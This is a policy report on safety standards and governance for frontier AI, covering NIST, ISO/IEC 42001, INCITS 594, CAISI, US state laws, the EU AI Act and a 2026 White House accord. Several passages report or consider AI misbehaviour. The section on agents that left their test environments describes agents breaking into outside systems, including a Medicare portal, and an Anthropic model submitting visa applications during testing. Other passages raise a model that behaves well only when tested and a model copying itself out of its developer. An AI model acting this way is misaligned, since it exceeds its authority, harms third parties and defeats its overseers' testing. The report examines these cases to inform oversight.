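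Governments had begun to bring the dates forward before December. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, set earlier deadlines for important federal systems. In October Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out NIST's own transition plan. Its dates appear in Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The main deadlines are now:

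| Systems | Date for the switch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | From January 1, 2027 | Otto |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical ones sooner | Anthropic |
| Google's own systems | 2029 | Otto |
| Most important federal civilian systems | End of 2030 for exchanging keys, end of 2031 for signatures | White House |
| Other users of NIST's standards | Old methods discouraged after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 | Ivezic, EconoTimes |

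The last row will probably change soon. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST has promised a faster timetable. The White House also ordered officials to propose a rule that would make federal contractors comply by the end of 2030.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, so a company with enough money and skilled staff can evidently move much faster when it believes the danger is real. Small utilities and hospitals have fewer options. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost more and could take down important systems, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised a "measured approach" for most users.

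A better long-term solution is to build systems whose cryptography is easy to replace, which specialists call crypto agility. NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* project has published advice on this and demonstrates ways to migrate faster. The owner of such a system could respond to a discovery like December's with a software update instead of a ten-year program.

### Opponents who read the standard

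Unlike a boiler code, a security standard has to work against people who may well study it for gaps. In September 2013, assessors certified the retailer Target under the payment card industry's private security standard. That November, thieves began to steal about 40 million card numbers from its stores. The standard required encryption for stored card data and for data crossing public networks, but the thieves' software copied the numbers from the cash registers' memory before any encryption. The gap in the standard was only part of the problem, because Target had also missed automated warnings about the intrusion.

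Attackers have also adapted to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022, a hacker with a stolen password sent an Uber contractor repeated login requests until the contractor approved one. The extra step worked as designed, and anyone completing a security checklist would have marked it as present.

Basic controls still stop a great deal of crime. Colonial Pipeline's attackers needed only one password, and the British government reports that organizations with its Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organizations are more likely to adopt the controls, so the controls probably account for only part of that difference. Past claims are also a poor guide to the worst attacks, because ordinary criminals can move on to an easier victim, while a foreign intelligence service that wants one company's designs will keep trying.

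An adversary may even help to write the standard. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST then withdrew the method. The International Organization for Standardization had also adopted it through a private consensus process.

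People who want to misuse a frontier AI model will search for whatever its safeguards miss, and a model that can recognize a test might behave well only while it is being tested. Cryptographers publish a design and let everyone attack it for years before they trust it. SIKE, a proposed encryption scheme, survived more than four years of that scrutiny before it was broken. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, which leaves much less time to find flaws.

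## Formal standards for frontier AI in the United States and Europe

Frontier AI models change in the time a committee takes to write and approve a standard, and so far developers have mostly written their own rules. By December 2025, twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The policies generally set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and commit the company to testing whether its models are approaching them.

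A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company has to agree that its thresholds are appropriate. A consensus standard could help with both problems, but existing general AI standards were not written for frontier models.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had told it to write one. Like the agency's cybersecurity framework, it is voluntary, sets no passing grade and leads to no certificate. The framework sorts the work into four functions:

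- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks and how the organization will handle them.
- Map: establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most and respond to them.

In the mapping stage, NIST asks an organization to specify why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. This is easy for a bank whose software screens loan applications, but harder for the developer of a frontier model, which has no single purpose and whose worst dangers come from uses the developer never intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

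Under the framework's one strong provision, an organization should safely stop development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present" until it can manage them. But NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, so the developer decides whether its model's risks require stopping.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The agency's AI topic page, which is now titled *Super intelligence*, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

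### What a company can certify under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023. It is a process standard that requires a company to have an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of how its systems affect people, internal audits and a way to correct failures. An annex lists nearly 40 controls, and the company must justify any that it leaves out. Unlike NIST's framework, the standard allows for certification by an outside auditor. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one.

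To see how much a certificate can leave open, suppose a developer sells an AI assistant to businesses. The underlying model could also guide a beginner through several difficult steps in producing a dangerous virus, but nobody at the company has tested for that. This example is invented. The company's file might look like this:

| What the auditor checks | What the company shows |
|---|---|
| Scope | The business assistant, but not the company's research models |
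| Risk criteria | A five-point scale based on privacy breaches, outages and complaints |
| Risk assessment | Sixty risks, with misuse rated "unlikely" because no customer has reported any |
| Risk treatment | A usage policy and a filter for banned topics |
| Testing | Accuracy and bias results for every release |
| Internal audit | Two late training records, since corrected |

The file is complete and the company has followed its own procedures, so the auditor issues the certificate. Everything in the file is true, but the virus never comes up because the standard doesn't list capabilities that a developer must test for or set results that a model must achieve.

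A good auditor might ask why the company judges misuse by counting complaints, and the standard would give her grounds to pursue the question. But she would first have to suspect a problem, and an auditor who reviews management systems may know little about virology. The company could also respond with a longer entry in its risk register instead of running a test. If it released a much more capable model six months later, the certificate could stay valid as long as the company kept following its procedures.

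The standard covers how a company is run, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that risk management is only one component of a management system. A manufacturer certified to ISO 13485 still needs FDA clearance to sell an infusion pump in the United States. No US law requires a similar federal review before a company releases a frontier model.

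### INCITS 594 and the Frontier Model Forum

INCITS 594, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is the American project that comes closest to filling this gap. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is an ANSI-accredited standards body. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join the work on June 16.

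The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and every stage of managing their risks to public safety and security. The word "unique" probably excludes subjects such as privacy and bias, which other standards already address. ANSI's two examples, advanced cybersecurity threats and biological threats, fit misuse better than loss of human control. But the chair of INCITS's AI committee, Rohit Israni, mentioned "increasingly autonomous and capable systems", so the committee may also cover loss of control.

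The project's most visible supporter is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Our mission* describes it as an industry-supported nonprofit that identifies best practices, supports standards and draws on its members' expertise. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed INCITS 594 in ANSI's announcement. ANSI also chose him to moderate a session on the project at its July summit, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and a research center at the University of California, Berkeley.

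The Forum had already tried to shape a related document, a "zero draft" that NIST was preparing for a standard on testing AI. A zero draft is a first text that a standards body can take over and finish. For bunk beds, federal staff had instead started from ASTM's text. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The request makes technical sense, since a test plan for a loan screener is of little use for testing a model that can write code and plan experiments. It also favors the Forum's members, who know more about testing such models than almost anyone else.

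As in older industries, the companies with the expertise to write the standards also have an interest in what they say. API is openly a lobby group. The Forum presents itself as a safety organization, but the companies behind it also lobby governments on AI. Whether those companies dominate INCITS 594 will depend on who else attends and votes. ANSI's announcement named Israni as chair of the AI committee but did not list its members, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the membership was balanced.

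In June the project was still recruiting participants, and ANSI gave no publication date. If INCITS takes four years, as ASTM did for its bunk bed standard, the standard will appear in 2030. Following a September 2026 accord with the White House, AI companies are also planning their own standards body, which may compete with the INCITS project for the same experts.

### CAISI, a tester without a veto

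The US government's technical work on frontier AI centers on CAISI, part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest change was probably due to Executive Order 14434 of September 29, which promoted the term "super intelligence" and also led NASA to revise its public pages, including Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*.

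CAISI evaluates American and foreign AI systems. It also signs voluntary agreements with developers that let it test their models for national security risks before release (NIST, 2026). Its predecessor signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

These tests could catch the dangerous capability that the auditor in the example missed. Government testers can bring in specialists on weapons and cyberattacks, and they can use classified information that a private auditor never sees. But CAISI is in a similar position to NIST after a building collapse, when NIST's engineers can explain what went wrong but cannot change the building code. Developers don't have to sign an agreement, and CAISI cannot keep a model off the market because it has no licensing power like the FDA's.

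CAISI also tries to speed up private standards. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, concerns AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and it funds research into how an agent can prove its identity. Its stated goals include security, wide adoption and US dominance of the technology. Reliable identification would help a bank know whose agent was requesting a transfer, but it would not stop that agent from doing something its owner never wanted.

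Two more recent documents deal more directly with severe risks:

- In October, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while a company trains or tests AI agents. They appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).
- On November 24, NIST published a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and invited comments until February 22. "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it.

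The uplift guidance could matter a good deal for standards, because a committee can't set a limit on how much a model may help a would-be attacker until laboratories can measure that help in the same way and get comparable results. Boiler engineers similarly needed an agreed way to measure the strength of steel.

### What the risk standards lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* compared the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards, including ISO 14971 for medical devices. The companies' policies name specific dangers, and some provide for outside testing and incident reports, which the general risk standards rarely cover. The standards, however, are better at making a company explain what it means by risk, why it chose a limit and whether its whole system works.

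Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues then listed what future standards for frontier AI should require at each stage:

| Stage | What a frontier AI standard should add |
|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Reasons for each threshold, and a link between thresholds and the severity and likelihood of harm |
| Identifying risks | A structured search for new risks as well as known ones, with reasons for the methods chosen |
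| Analyzing risks | Evidence beyond model tests, including whether existing safeguards work |
| Evaluating risks | Options fixed in advance, such as stopping development or withholding a release, and clear rules on who takes part in the decision |
| Treating risks | Reasons for choosing each safeguard, proof that it works and a procedure for judging the risk that remains |

A threshold based on capability alone treats two equally capable models alike, no matter how many people can use them. Suppose two models pass the same threshold for helping a beginner make a biological weapon. One company gives its model to 1,000 vetted scientists, and the other offers its model to a billion people. If one user in 10 million would attempt such misuse, the first company should expect almost no attempts and the second should expect 100. Safeguards that stop 99% of those 100 attempts would still let one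 through.

The one-in-10-million figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to estimate. A device manufacturer can estimate how often a key sticks by pressing it many times, but nobody has a comparable record of people attempting mass murder with a frontier model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts problems by whether experts lack scientific agreement, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what everyone agrees on. An INCITS committee could soon agree on who may stop a release and what options that person has, because other industries already have such rules. Agreement among committee members would not, however, produce a reliable estimate of how likely a first catastrophe is.

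Both papers have many authors from organizations that develop or promote standards, so it is unsurprising that they believe better standards would help. That background also makes their criticism of existing standards more persuasive. They say that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks. They also note that ISO reviews its standards every five years and the IEC reviews its own every three to 12 years.

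Improving the text of the standards would not show which developers follow them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) concludes that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate or whether their practices meet relevant standards.

### Britain's case for practices first

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, thinks formal standards should come later. It first wants to help developers establish best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", and it is not asking for mandatory rules. The Institute set out this position in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12 after the prime minister promised to work toward principles and standards for the most capable systems.

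It argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models. The most urgent need is for technical practices and controls that deal with risks during development, because dangers now appear before a model is released.

An inspector checked a boiler before anyone fired it up, and the FDA reviews a pump before anyone sells it. By contrast, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A check at the point of sale would come too late if a model did harm from inside the developer's network.

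The Institute has a good argument for leaving standards until later, since a committee can't standardize a control that nobody has gotten to work yet, but it should say when the standards will follow. American offshore regulators also let the industry develop its safety practices first, and 17 years passed between the first edition of API's RP 75 and the rule that made it binding.

### How state laws use the standards

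US states have given voluntary AI standards legal weight without waiting for INCITS. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc found that they do so in quite different ways.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and disclose to what extent it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards.

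A disclosure rule doesn't make a company follow any particular standard, so a developer could truthfully report that it uses very little of ISO/IEC 42001. However, California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives a private policy some legal force. Pipeline operators must likewise follow the cybersecurity plans they write, but the TSA has to approve those plans first. An AI developer in California can publish a weak framework without anyone's approval.

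Texas instead gives companies a legal incentive to follow a recognized framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. It also provides an affirmative defense, meaning that a company can escape liability for a violation by proving certain facts. A company can use one version of this defense if it substantially complies with NIST's framework, or another recognized one, and discovers the violation through its own internal review. Because NIST's framework sets no threshold for compliance, courts may have to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

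Two other states show how unsettled the approach is. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to consider outside standards in their risk management. Colorado was the first state to require companies to align with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, but a state working group proposed a revision that would remove those references.

Standards can matter in court even where no statute mentions them. Fryc expects judges to treat NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of reasonable care, as they do with standards in other industries. He also cites cases that went against manufacturers who had followed their industry's standards. In a dispute over punitive damages, for example, compliance helped General Motors less because the company had resisted safer designs for economic reasons.

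Lawsuits are a weak defense against the worst outcomes. They come after the harm, and an accident that killed thousands of people could easily cost more than the responsible company is worth.

### California's first year

In November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published an assessment of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public officials some power to check it.

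That year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and some gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The report predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step but says that California still has three large tasks. The state has to strengthen the system of evaluators who can check companies' claims, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which could make AI advance much faster than any legislature can act.

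The "verify" half of the policy therefore still lags behind the "trust" half. The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. One has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union tied its law to standards much more tightly. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows the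 standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organizations, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission wanted the work finished by April 2025, more than a year before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

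The committee missed that deadline and a later one in August. On October 30, 2025, a standard on quality management became its first draft to reach public consultation. CEN and CENELEC explained that each text, once drafted, also had to go through editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultation and a vote, which would push the work into 2026.

The work was also delayed because the Commission made its request before legislators had agreed on the Act, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. They also couldn't just adopt the international standards, because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organization meet its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. There is no settled test for whether a hiring system, for example, respects someone's rights.

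In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures intended to get the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its consultation vote could skip the final vote. These measures save time at the risk of missing mistakes, a trade-off NERC is also making in its new process for grid standards.

EU legislators also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Companies had argued that they couldn't prepare for requirements whose technical details didn't exist. That was a fair complaint, but the postponement meant that a late private committee had delayed a public law. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards bodies fail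 to deliver, but the Commission preferred to wait, as American regulators had with a similar power over feeding tubes.

The delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it seems, because the 2023 request covered high-risk uses of AI, not the general-purpose models those uses rely on.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. With no harmonised standard to rely on, the EU used a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers and civil society groups. They started in autumn 2024 and published the final text on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. They could work faster than CEN and CENELEC partly because the experts who chaired the groups settled the text themselves, without needing a vote by national standards bodies.

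The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models on the market. It requires a developer to assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The code promises a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (METR, 2025), and defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice. This target is much more ambitious than the "lowest common denominator" that critics saw in API's drilling standards.

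Developers must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that internal auditors could do this, as they already do at banks and publicly listed companies. Internal auditors can see confidential work that outsiders can't, but they are still employees of the company.

The code sets firm deadlines for a first report on serious incidents:

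| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to people's health | 15 days |

Developers then have to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which advocates for AI safety. They must also check sources such as news reports and research papers for incidents they did not discover themselves. If companies comply, regulators could learn from near-misses and smaller failures, as the boiler insurers did.

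The code's drafters, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They are not neutral, but the chapter does go further than ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework in specifying what a frontier developer should examine. Its main weakness, also seen with medical devices, is that each developer still defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge the result.

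Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

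Signatories can cite the code as evidence that they comply, but they do not get the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. The Act provides for such a standard to replace the code eventually, but the Commission's 2023 request did not cover one.

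## The White House accord and the AI companies' own standards body

In the United States, six companies agreed on a one-page safety accord in about a week, whereas the EU's code of practice took most of a year to draft. The companies' leaders signed the accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Three of the six (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) also plan to found their own standards body.

Neither arrangement is a voluntary consensus standard, because neither has the five attributes in OMB's definition:

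| Attribute | The accord | The planned standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Meta's chief executive sent a draft to invited executives | Three companies are planning it in private |
| Balance | Five AI developers and a chipmaker signed, along with the president | All three founders are AI developers |
| Due process | No public draft or comment period | No procedures announced |
| Appeals | None | None announced |
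| Consensus | Agreement among the signers only | Agreement among the founders only |

The planned body could still adopt open procedures before it launches. A document can be useful without such procedures, as NIST's cybersecurity guidance is. But the 1995 Act directs agencies to use standards from consensus bodies, so no agency has a duty to rely on the accord or the planned body. People outside the companies and the White House had no formal way to object to the accord's text.

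### A voluntary review with a private rulebook

The accord followed an earlier attempt at voluntary oversight, an executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, that set up a government review of the most capable models before their release. Developers can give national security agencies early access during a 30-day window, but the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). President Biden's earlier order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 17 months before he signed his own, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

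Officials then discussed the details with the largest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at an August 4 White House meeting that produced a framework for the review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration kept the framework private and that smaller labs objected. On September 9, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly.

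The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. In its view, Trump has created the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress, because his administration determines which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it. That claim goes well beyond the terms of the order. But a company that sells to the government, or needs its permission to export, may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

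The secrecy is a problem whichever description is closer. The paywalled standards in the copyright dispute could be bought, but a developer that wasn't at the meeting can't read these criteria, so it can't prepare for the review. Outsiders also can't tell whether the criteria are strict.

### Agents that left their test environments

The June order dealt with models that were about to go on the market. Over the summer, companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, in several cases while the developers were still testing them. The case that drew the most attention was OpenAI's, in which agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. There were several others:

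- Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorization, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- Meta disclosed a case in which a model reached beyond its test environment.
- OpenAI agents accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tried to hack an Education Department website.
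- An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported.

The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Engineers can learn a lot from incidents like these, as boiler insurers did from cracked plates, but other developers may repeat the mistake during a three-month delay. The incidents also expose a weakness in the June order, which provides for a review only shortly before release.

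### What the six companies signed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the accord's main architect. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch the following week. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code a year earlier.

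Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls: the company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. Internal checking: a separate team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
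3. External audit: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. Board oversight: an independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Besides Trump, Zuckerberg and Huang, the signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

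Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft's absence from the signers is striking because the company helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which supports formal standards for frontier AI. No Chinese or European developer signed either, so a business that finds the signers' models too restricted has plenty of alternatives.

One strength of the accord is that it applies during training, when several of the summer's incidents happened. It also gives engineers more than one way to get a warning to the board. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it names several specific dangers that a developer must control.

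The accord sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and no test that a model must pass. The companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of its steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

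The promises could still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a share prospectus. Anthropic has drafted a prospectus, so it has to be careful about what it tells investors. But the FTC or the investors would have to prove that the company misrepresented its safety practices, and the accord is so general that a company could defend almost any reasonable effort as compliance.

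### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

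Another incident prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told AI labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

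On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
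| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Setting dates two months after the signing is fast for any industry. MMS, the offshore drilling regulator, spent three years watching to see whether companies would adopt a voluntary safety program.

The deadlines are in an odd order, however, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee should meet by the day those standards are due, so its first review may have very little evidence about whether the controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold this meeting.

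The table has no deadline for completing an audit. A company could hire a firm on December 31, agree on a two-year project and still meet every deadline listed. Auditors report to the board committee, and the four commitments don't require anyone to publish the results, so the public may never learn what they found.

"Minimum internal standards" is also ambiguous. If each company writes its own, the six may set different minimums, and a company with strict standards could look worse in its audit than one with lax standards that are easier to meet.

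### Rules for the auditors

Avani Desai runs Schellman, an auditing firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, a November article for Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality.

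She gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls. The firm tests them and writes a favorable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, although the largest risks were outside its scope. The firm may even have helped design the controls it is judging.

Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships with a developer before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their work to outside review. She also thinks an audit needs two kinds of expertise. People who test models understand how a model behaves and how someone might attack it, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. A team with only auditing skills could easily miss the dangerous virus in the hypothetical ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

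Schellman sells this kind of audit, as the article discloses. An executive at A-LIGN, another auditing firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Accreditation would probably bring both firms business and keep some cheaper rivals out.

Their commercial interest is a good reason to question the remedy, but the problem they describe is real. The one-page accord does not define independence. Auditors also need oversight, as the FDA found with its testing laboratories. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, presumably pays it, and can replace it, and no agency assesses the auditor's work.

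A fair definition of independence would have to address evaluators that receive free access to a developer's models, hope for more work from the company or employ its former staff. Banning all such ties could exclude almost everyone with the necessary skills. The likely compromise is to ban the worst conflicts, such as evaluators auditing controls they designed themselves, and to require disclosure of the rest.

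### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A standards body could write the missing definitions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which is based largely on an article in The Information. The details come from people familiar with the plan, not a published charter.

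The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. These areas closely match the gaps in the accord. With a shared standard for incident reports, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach within days, and certification would define "independent external auditor".

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft executive order would have helped create one, but it did not get enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it. They hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people for chief executive. As of those September reports, they had not specified what enforcement powers it would have.

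With a few members and a small staff, the Authority could publish rules much sooner than INCITS, whose committee is still working on a consensus standard for frontier AI. It could also draw on test results that companies would not share with a large committee. However, the companies with the most to lose from a strict rule would decide how strict it is. All three founders also lobby governments, so API's history is relevant, although the Authority itself might stay out of politics.

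### How FINRA gets its power

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules. It is also a self-regulatory organization under federal supervision, like NERC in the power industry, and most of its power depends on that supervision:

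| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join | No law would make a developer join |
| Approval of rules | The SEC must approve significant rules, after public comment | No federal role |
| Fines | FINRA can fine firms and individuals | Not set out |
| Expulsion | An expelled brokerage generally can't do business with the public | An expelled developer could keep training and selling models |

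Compulsory membership makes the other powers effective. A brokerage that dislikes a FINRA rule can comply, appeal or close, whereas a developer that dislikes one of the Authority's rules could leave. The developers most likely to stay out are those whose practices would need to change most.

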